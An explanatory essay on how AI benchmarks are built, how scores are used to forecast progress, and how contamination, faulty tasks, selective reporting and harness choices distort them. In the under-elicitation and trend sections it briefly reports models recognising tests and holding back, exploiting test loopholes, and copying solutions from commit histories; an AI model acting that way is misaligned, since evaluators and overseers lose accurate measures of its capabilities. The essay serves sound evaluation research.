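# Why benchmarks are used to track AI progress and to forecast it

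## What a benchmark is and why forecasters rely on it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and a procedure for running models on it. A model is a trained AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Because every model is given the same tasks and scored by the same rule, researchers can compare models from different companies and years. Companies quote the results when they release a model, and researchers, investors and governments use them to track how fast AI is advancing. Forecasters plot the best scores against time and extend the line to judge what later models will be able to do.

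### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and metric that together represent some task or set of abilities, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Adoption matters because a test that only one laboratory runs gives no scores from other laboratories to compare. For a language model, the parts to know about are the tasks, the scoring rule, the harness and the date. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

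A question from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is simple enough to follow all the way through. The essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes MMLU as 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Suppose one of them concerns cell biology and offers four lettered answers, of which C is correct. The harness pastes the question and the options into a template, often with a few solved examples in front, and sends the text to the model. The model returns some text of its own. The harness searches that text for a letter, compares the letter with the answer key, and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. After the last question it takes the average:

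$$S(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(m(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *m(xᵢ)* is model *m*'s answer to question *i*, *yᵢ* is the answer in the key, and *s* is the scoring rule. A single question changes an MMLU score by 0.007 percentage points.

Small choices at every step can affect a score, so a score quoted without its harness is incomplete. If the model names the right part of the cell but leaves out the letter, its answer gets 0 under a strict scoring rule and 1 under a lenient one. Douwe Kiela and colleagues at the software company Contextual AI noted in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) that leaderboards supposedly reporting the same thing had ranked language models very differently. For longer tasks, the harness may also give the model a terminal or a web browser, and automatic checks or human graders then assess the finished work.

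A benchmark score is also an estimate of how a model would perform on new items of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the conditions for this: the items are independent of the model (for instance, nobody trained it on them), they are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them. When these conditions hold, a score *p* on *n* right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). At a score of 80 percent, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points on MMLU but 4 points on a 100-question test, so a two-point lead on the shorter test may well be due to chance.

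Forecasters usually date a score by the model's release, because anyone can test an old model years later. The frontier score at a given date is the best score any model has reached on the benchmark by then. It never falls, so the useful information is how fast it rises. It also tends to be slightly too high, because it is the maximum of many noisy results.

### From speech recognition to language models

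Benchmarks came to AI from the computer industry. From 1962, the Auerbach Corporation, a consultancy, published reports comparing machines on standard tasks to help buyers choose between them. AI researchers adopted the practice under pressure. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, recounts how John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter as a field of "glamor" and "deceit" and discouraged further funding. Funding returned in the mid-1980s. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA (the research agency of the US Defense Department), proposed overcoming this distrust by grading projects on shared test data.

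*Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes how this "common task" method worked. The organisers published a detailed task definition and evaluation plan at the start. The US standards agency, now called NIST, wrote and published the scoring software. Researchers received training and development data, while the organisers held back the final test data for periodic public evaluations.

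*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the first of DARPA's speech benchmarks, which used two sets of 100 recorded sentences, one for systems adapted to a particular speaker and one for systems meant for any speaker. The plan had called for 1,200 sentences in each set, but the number was cut after participants considered how long their machines would need. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right without adding or dropping any. The rules also set spelling conventions, so "it's" had to be written as IT+S and the year 1987 as three words. Contractors still used their own scoring software in that round. Pallett forbade them to tune a system on the test sentences but let them run the sentences repeatedly to compare methods, and he conceded that such runs amount to training on the test.

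Under this method, researchers who had objected to tests twice a year began testing themselves every hour, according to Liberman, and funders had a number they could follow from year to year. NIST plotted the results in a trend chart, reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, which shows word error rate by year from 1988, with separate tests for read, broadcast and conversational speech. Researchers also began replacing old tests early on. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* introduced a harder speech test to replace one that DARPA's programme had used for five years. From some thirty years of such campaigns, Liberman drew a rule that is already a simple forecasting model: error rates decline by a fixed percentage each year, down to a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data.

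Other fields followed. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but had become the norm ten years later. In computer vision, the decisive test was the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition held from 2010 to 2017 that used about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes its main scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's five most confident guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, which helped turn the field towards deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

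Language tests then grew broader. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) averaged scores on nine tasks into a single number. Models saturated it within a year, meaning that the leaders scored too close to the ceiling for the test to separate them, and its creators released a harder successor. MMLU covers 57 subjects. The essay on the emerging science of benchmarks identifies two changes since the ImageNet period. Developers now train models on huge collections of web text, so testers can't be sure which questions a model has already seen, a problem called contamination. And a single model can attempt almost any task, so benchmarks bundle many tasks and have to combine the results.

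### Other evidence a forecaster could use

Forecasters can ask experts instead of using benchmarks, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The advantage of asking experts is that they can answer questions about anything, including machines that nobody has built. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same target, was 2116, 69 years later. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than the medians from a year before, and a change of framing alone can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years. The dates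 are also too far away to show forecasters soon which experts judge well.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is easier to count. Its growth follows from hardware costs and investment, and Sarma and colleagues rank it among the inputs that have predictive value. But to predict what a model can do from its training compute, a forecaster needs to know how the two are related, and measuring that requires testing models. Compute trends therefore supplement benchmarks more than they replace them.

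Revenue and adoption are closer to the consequences most people care about, but they depend on price, habit and salesmanship as well as capability. They also lag, because customers can only pay for a model that already exists. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that if the market is strongly winner-take-all, a small lead in capability could bring the leading developers most of the value. A forecaster could then infer little about the size of the technical advance from a doubling of revenue.

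Set against these, a benchmark score has some practical strengths. Anyone with access to the tasks and the model can run the test again. The result has a date, and American and Chinese companies' models can be compared on the same terms. A score can also settle a forecasting question, such as "Will any model score above 90 percent on this test by 31 December?" People who disagree about much else in AI will accept the answer, provided they agreed on the test harness beforehand. Such questions can be resolved within months, so forecasters can learn from their errors. This is valuable because Sarma and colleagues find a shortage of resolved forecasts in the field.

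Benchmarks also have clear weaknesses. People build them from tasks that they can package and grade, which leaves out much valuable work. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Test scores also can't settle whether a hospital will buy a model or a regulator will allow it, so forecasters still have to ask people who know hospitals and regulators.

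### What people want to learn from benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, builds benchmarks and so has a stake in their usefulness. Its list of nine questions is still a good guide to benchmarks' practical uses, partly because Epoch AI is frank about how incomplete the answers are.

Several of the questions concern work and money. One is whether AI can move from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. Epoch AI's polling indicates that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Some benchmarks test larger pieces of work. MirrorCode requires a model to write a large software package from scratch, and in the Remote Labor Index people grade AI work on real freelance projects against human reference work. The most open-ended example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, though it resembles a case study more than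 a test. Epoch AI also wants to track fields where a new capability would have large effects, such as cybersecurity, operating ordinary computer programs, and guiding technicians who repair machines. Another question is how far other developers lag behind the leaders, and whether the gap is the same in every domain.

Other questions are about the sources of progress, such as why scores in seemingly unrelated fields rise together, how much more a model can do if it is allowed to think for longer, whether training in one domain carries over to others, and whether a model can learn from repeated attempts at a task. The last question matters for safety as well as commerce, because a test before release can't show the upper limit of a model's abilities if the model improves with use. Epoch AI's benchmark for this kind of learning has a model play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and models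 have so far gained little, if anything, from the repetition.

The remaining two questions are whether AI can produce new ideas and whether it can do AI research. If it could do AI research, each advance might speed up the next, and Epoch AI would like a full set of research benchmarks as an early indicator of this. It says this is difficult because the most important research happens inside companies that outsiders can barely observe, and because a test at realistic scale would need a lot of expensive computing.

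### Ranking, rate and projection

People use benchmarks to rank current models, measure the rate of progress, and project future capability. They often confuse these uses, but each requires stronger assumptions than the one before.

A ranking is enough to show which models lead and which trail, provided that other reasonable tests of the same ability would put them in roughly the same order. ImageNet did well by this standard. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by the original method and found that models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images but kept the same order. Rankings on bundles of language tasks are less stable. The essay on the emerging science of benchmarks warns that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the models at the top.

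To measure a rate, a forecaster has to compare the size of gains as well as their order, so the scale matters. ImageNet's winning error rates, from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), show why this is difficult. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Year | Winner | Error | Average yearly fall since the previous row, in points | The same fall, as a share of the remaining error |
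|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | (before deep learning) | 28.2% | | |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 5.9 | 24% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 4.9 | 36% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 21% |

Progress was about nine times slower at the end than at the beginning when measured in percentage points. When measured as a share of the remaining error, it sped up in the middle and was nearly as fast at the end as at the beginning. Both measures rank the winners the same way. Whether vision research was slowing down depends on which measure we use, and we can't determine from the scores which one is right. The same problem arises when we ask whether AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI recommends its Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale estimated from many benchmarks, for answering that question.

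Projection also assumes that the pattern will last. Between 2010 and 2014 the winning error fell by 30 percent a year on average. A forecaster who had extended that percentage in 2014 would have predicted an error of about 2.3 percent for 2017, almost exactly the actual result. Extending the average fall in percentage points instead would have given minus 9 percent, which is impossible. Liberman's rule for speech recognition would have favoured the percentage, so a forecaster could have made the accurate prediction at the time. Still, this is one case, worked out after the fact, on a benchmark that stayed useful for unusually long.

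### The argument from benchmark trends

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that in any inference from benchmark scores, a measurement and some assumptions together imply a conclusion. A conclusion about what AI will be able to do in the real world in some later year needs four premises.

1. **A score reflects an ability wider than the test.** The ability that a benchmark is meant to measure is its construct. On this premise, a model that answers more MMLU questions correctly would also do better on comparable questions that nobody wrote down.
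2. **Scores from different dates fit on one meaningful scale.** A forecaster can then compare the gain of one year with the gain of another, even where the tests and harnesses have changed in between.
3. **The past course of that scale indicates its future.** Campolo finds this expectation in the ordinary habits of the field, where researchers replace an exhausted benchmark with a harder one and count on similar improvements to follow.
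4. **Movement on the scale indicates what happens outside the test.** As the number rises, models become able to do more in offices, laboratories and software companies, or in the hands of criminals.

Not every forecast depends on all four premises. Predicting next year's best score on a single test requires only the harness to stay the same and the trend to continue. Predicting from the same chart when AI will take over a profession also requires the premises about what the test measures and what its scores imply outside the test.

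## Whether a score measures the ability it names

Most people who look at a model's score on a mathematics benchmark want to know whether it can do mathematics, not just whether it can answer those particular questions. The first premise of the argument from benchmark trends is what allows them to infer this from the score. Psychologists can't observe personality traits directly, so they have to make a similar inference, and they call the property that justifies it construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what interests us. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. For example, a spelling test may be good evidence that a pupil can spell but poor evidence that she can write.

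### How a score and an ability come apart

GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its questions ask for a short answer that must match the key exactly. Suppose a question asks how many buns a baker has if she fills 14 boxes of 12 and has 9 left over. A model trained on this question and its answer can produce 177 without any reasoning. Another model may correctly work out that it needs 14 × 12 + 9 but make a multiplication error, answer 187 and score 0 despite having done the reasoning.

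GSM8K's creators noticed the problem with arithmetic and gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead accept an unevaluated expression as an answer, so that scores don't depend on whether each tester supplies a calculator. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they want more clarity when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the questions also test reading comprehension. They have a similar concern about AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

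Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, writes out what a score depends on. In simplified form:

$$Y = h(\theta;\,p,\,r,\,j)+\varepsilon$$

A model's benchmark score depends on its ability, but also on the version of the benchmark, the prompts and tools, the budget of tokens or attempts, the judge or scoring procedure, and chance. Forecasters want to know the model's ability, but they observe its score. Most of the known faults of benchmarks are ways for the score to change while the ability stays the same.

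### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Much of the recent criticism builds on a 2021 position paper by Raji and colleagues, who examined ImageNet and the GLUE family of language tests and objected to treating them as measures of general vision or language understanding. DARPA's early benchmarks were based on practical jobs, such as transcribing speech, so researchers could check whether the test resembled the job. They can't make that comparison for "visual understanding," which doesn't correspond to a particular job. Raji and colleagues argue that a real test of a general ability would take its tasks from a theory of that ability, whereas benchmark builders mostly used whatever data they could easily get. This is a good reason to distrust broad labels, but two case studies can't show how often scores are misleading, or by how much.

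Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, had 29 experts review 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. The team had started with 46,114 papers and narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model. About 78 percent of the reviewed papers defined what they were trying to measure, though nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4 percent, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Some of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

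The review mainly shows that benchmark builders seldom argue that their benchmarks are valid. A benchmark without such an argument may still measure the ability it names well. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, some of which forecasters follow closely.

Combining many benchmarks can help reduce the errors of single ones, but a factor that many scores share isn't necessarily an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis by one of the review's authors, analyses results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores. Kearns first applied factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain the pattern of scores on many tests. The dominant factor appeared to reflect mostly the models' size. Kearns then built a statistical model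 in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It fitted the data more economically than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that condenses a language model's scores into a few numbers without allowing for measurement error. Averaging removes only errors that are independent of each other, so it doesn't correct for a company tuning its model to every popular test, which raises all the scores together.

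Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why scores in different fields rise together. Companies may work on each field separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure that every new model improves in all of them. Or there may be an underlying general capability, comparable to IQ in humans. If only the first explanation were true, a high score would be little evidence of ability on tasks that no company had worked on. Some of Epoch AI's results count against this. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, and they do nearly as well on the MirrorCode software tasks in rare programming languages as in common ones. Scores therefore seem to reflect some ability beyond the tested tasks, but Epoch AI leaves open how far it extends, especially to work that is hard to check.

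### Contamination

Contamination almost always raises scores. People post a test's questions and solutions on the web, and developers collect them along with other training text. Bean and colleagues think some contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form of contamination, in which researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular test and drop the others, so the whole field gradually adapts to the test even if no model was trained on the questions.

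One way to detect contamination is to write a new test in the same style and compare a model's scores on the old and new questions. A drop isn't proof by itself, because the new questions may be harder. Models trained before the original test came out are a useful control, since they can't have seen it. If those models lose 3 points on the new questions and recent models lose 11, the extra 8 points suggest contamination. Models did worse on the rebuilt ImageNet test but kept their order, which looks more like the result of harder images than of memorisation by particular models. Bean and colleagues report significant drops on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and think contamination is the likely cause.

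Testers can also make small changes to existing questions. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted performance drastically. A model may fail the altered question because it had memorised the original, or because its method depends too much on the wording. Either explanation weakens the case for treating the score as a measure of arithmetic reasoning.

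The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and has to repair the code. Tests written by the project's own programmers then check the repair. OpenAI published the set in 2024, stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

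OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to test whether other models had memorized the problems. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. A judge model rated how much specific information the tested model revealed, and another judge checked the strong cases to see whether GPT-5 had leaked the answer. All three tested models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce an original repair or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to produce the problem text and the correct code change.

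OpenAI published examples of contamination but didn't estimate how many points it added. One of its findings gives an idea of the size: GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test, and the frontier score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. The effect of contamination could therefore be as large as the progress people were trying to measure, but we can't attribute the whole rise to it because earlier models may have passed some of the same problems.

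Answers can also leak during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

### Faulty tasks

A faulty task can lower a score if its tests are so strict that they reject correct work, or raise it if they are so lenient that they accept incomplete work.

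Experts chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 candidates, with three people checking the quality of each. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 problems (27.6 percent of the set) that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality that the description hadn't asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only one.

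The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the full set. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, and the leading models had already reached 80.9. This would explain much of the slowdown in scores that had prompted the audit. Lenient tests were also hard to find this way, because models tend to pass them and OpenAI was looking at problems that a model had failed.

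OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Software agents with human supervision then judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4 percent of the whole set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). Both groups looked only at the flagged tasks, so they couldn't have caught faults that the filter missed.

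The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones can score at most 72.6 percent. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers' count is right. Lenient tests, lucky guesses at unstated requirements and memorised solutions could all produce such passes.

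An independent check supports the leniency explanation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and found that lenient tests were a very common fault. One task was supposed to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. The post also describes a task whose tests required an old bug to remain, so a model that followed the instructions correctly would fail. A random sample is better than a sample of failures for finding lenient tests, although this sample was small and the check relied heavily on Claude's reading of the code.

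### Selective reporting and tuning to the test

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users write their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. On the usual scale, a model with rating *R*ₐ beats one with rating *R*ᵦ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

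so a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests between 243 models. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and then published only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. This selection biases the published rating. If the versions are identical and each rating has a standard error of *σ*, the best of two ratings will exceed the true rating by 0.56*σ* on average, the best of ten by about 1.5*σ* and the best of fifty by about 2.2*σ*. More votes reduce *σ* and therefore the bias.

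Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, though in a summary box in the same paper the gain is given as about 100 points for ten versions. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

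In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed the size of the effect. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as users cast new votes. It correctly noted that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap. If the published ranges are 95 percent intervals, the standard error of the difference between their ratings is about 15 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, since its policy allows any developer to submit several versions if there is capacity. Among other changes, it promised that if more than ten versions were tested in parallel, it would mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had been cast for it.

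A technical note defending the Arena, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions. If one version is actually better, helping a company find it is part of a leaderboard's job. This is a fair objection to the 50-point figure, but it assumes that the version that wins more votes is more capable. The company may instead have found the version that best suits the tastes of Arena voters, and new votes would confirm that preference. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the Arena's first replies avoided this question of incentives.

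Singh and colleagues have some evidence that such tuning works. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Still, a large gain on ArenaHard with little gain elsewhere is what we would expect when training improves a score more than the ability behind it. Epoch AI calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where developers pursue high scores while their models lag in the capabilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

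### Harness, budget and hidden ability

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to explore them, infer the rules and goals, and plan its actions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with a different harness, at about $19,000. These scores and costs come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

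The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can carry over from one step to the next. The standard harness lets it keep notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so earlier work stays available. Without that reasoning, a model may have to work out a game's rules repeatedly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

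The right score to use depends on the question. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the standard harness as provider-neutral, which makes it suitable for comparing models from different companies. Someone who wants to know what a customer could achieve with Astra would prefer a harness that uses the model's own features. OpenAI had argued for this five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With retained reasoning and condensed histories, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI obviously benefits from higher scores, but it reasonably objects that a low score may be due to the harness and not the model.

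Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9 percent. The Next Web found that many reports, including one of its own, had compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from a different harness, the standard one. With the same harness for both models, the gain was 54.9 points. The change of harness accounted for the other 37.2 points of the apparent gain.

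Under-elicitation occurs when a score falls short of what a model can do because the tester hasn't drawn out its full ability. The cause can be a weak harness or too few attempts. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which repeated trials showed that models could complete tasks they usually failed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, which usually inflates scores.

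### When an error changes the trend

A score can be inaccurate and still be useful for forecasting. If the measured score is the true score plus a bias, its yearly change is the true yearly change plus the yearly change in the bias. A constant bias therefore shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but a bias that grows over time changes the slope.

Suppose models' real success rate on a type of task rises by 10 percentage points a year, and a forecaster in year 3 wants to know when it will reach 90 percent. In one scenario, a poor harness lowers every score by 8 points. In another, the test gradually leaks into training data, which inflates scores by a further 3 points each year.

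| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Points per year | Forecast wait until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Constant bias of −8 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 62 | 10 | 2.8 years |
| Bias growing by 3 a year | 40 | 53 | 66 | 79 | 13 | 0.8 years |

With the constant bias, the forecaster gets the speed of progress right but the date wrong by 0.8 years, for any threshold on the line. With the growing bias, the forecaster overestimates the speed by 30 percent, and the error in the date is larger for thresholds further ahead.

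A constant fault in a benchmark can produce a growing bias. If a fraction *f* of the tasks is impossible to pass, the measured score is (1 − *f*) times the success rate on the sound tasks. With *f* at 16.4 percent, the figure calculated for SWE-bench Verified, the measured score in our example would rise from 33.4 to 58.5 points instead of from 40 to 70, and measured progress would be 8.4 points a year. Contamination can later reverse the effect, because a model that has memorized the original solutions starts to pass the impossible tasks too. A forecaster could then see progress slow down and speed up again while the real ability improved at a steady rate.

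Contamination is the most likely of these errors to grow, since a public test has been on the web longer each year. Selective reporting adds slowly to the trend if companies test more and more versions. With a standard error of 10 rating points, going from ten private versions to fifty adds about 7 points. A change of harness shifts scores once, and a forecaster can remove the shift if someone has run at least a few models on both harnesses. Under-elicitation could flatten the trend if better models are also better at recognising tests and hold back when they do. Bengio and colleagues report that this recognition is a growing problem, but nobody can correct a trend for it without knowing by how many points it lowers scores.

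Revising a test can change the slope of the trend line as well as move it up or down. Costa examined seven models that had results on both versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Each doubling of task length on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). Progress would therefore look about a fifth faster after the revision, even for the same models. Seven models are too few to settle the exact figure.

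### Defences and their costs

Keeping the tasks secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible only because the tasks were public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide part or all of their procedure. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to that company's servers. A weaker measure is to put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the test files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. This works only if developers do the filtering and nobody copies the questions without the string.

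Using new tasks limits contamination without requiring that they stay secret permanently. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts from its users every day, though companies can still learn what kind of prompts and answers its users like. Having experts write new tasks is more expensive. OpenAI says it takes a lot of resources for GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. New tasks also complicate forecasting, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent change in slope between two versions of a benchmark would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both, far more than the six or seven available in the cases he studied.

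Audits help find and correct faulty tasks. They used to take a lot of expert time, but OpenAI says that models can now do much of the inspection. Audits work best if they include tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail, because checking only the failures would mostly correct errors that lower scores.

A fixed harness keeps scores comparable over time, but it can disadvantage new models that rely on features newer than the harness. Choosing the best harness for each model avoids this problem but makes it harder to separate progress in models from progress in harnesses. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores and identified the harness for each. This takes more work, but it lets a forecaster plot Astra's 62.7 percent on the same trend line as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent and treat 99.9 percent as a separate estimate of what Astra can do with better support.

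## Why tests stop being informative and how their scores are joined

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks, no contamination and an unchanging harness would have scores that are awkward to plot against time, because they must stay between 0 and 100 percent while models keep improving. A forecaster needs to know how the same amount of improvement changes the score at different points in that range, and how to continue the trend on a harder test once the old one stops being informative. The second premise of the argument from benchmark trends, that scores from different dates fit on one meaningful scale, depends on both.

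### How steady progress becomes an S-shaped curve

Educational testers faced a similar problem with pupils who had sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, describes each test-taker and each question by a few numbers. The version that AI researchers commonly use treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\big(a(C-D)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

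*C* is the model's latent capability, which researchers can't observe directly and estimate from its scores. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50 percent. The slope *a* determines how quickly the score rises around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one task can soon do most of the others.

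Suppose a benchmark has *a* = 2 and *D* = 0, and each year's best model is one unit more capable than the last.

| Year | Capability *C* | Expected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2% | |
| 1 | −1 | 12% | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 10 |

The models improved by the same amount every year, but someone who watched only the scores would think they had started slowly, made breakthroughs for two years and then stalled.

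A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25 percent, so researchers subtract the guessing rate and rescale, which turns a raw score of 40 percent into 20 percent. The curve also needs adjusting when faulty tasks make it level off below 100 percent, as they probably did on SWE-bench Verified.

To undo the curve, a forecaster can convert each score *S* into log-odds, ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)). Under the logistic model this equals *a*(*C* − *D*), so the five scores in the table become −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and progress looks steady again. When scores are close to 100 percent, a steady rise in log-odds is nearly equivalent to Liberman's rule for speech recognition, that the error rate falls by a fixed percentage each year. A 30 percent annual fall adds about 0.36 to the log-odds each year.

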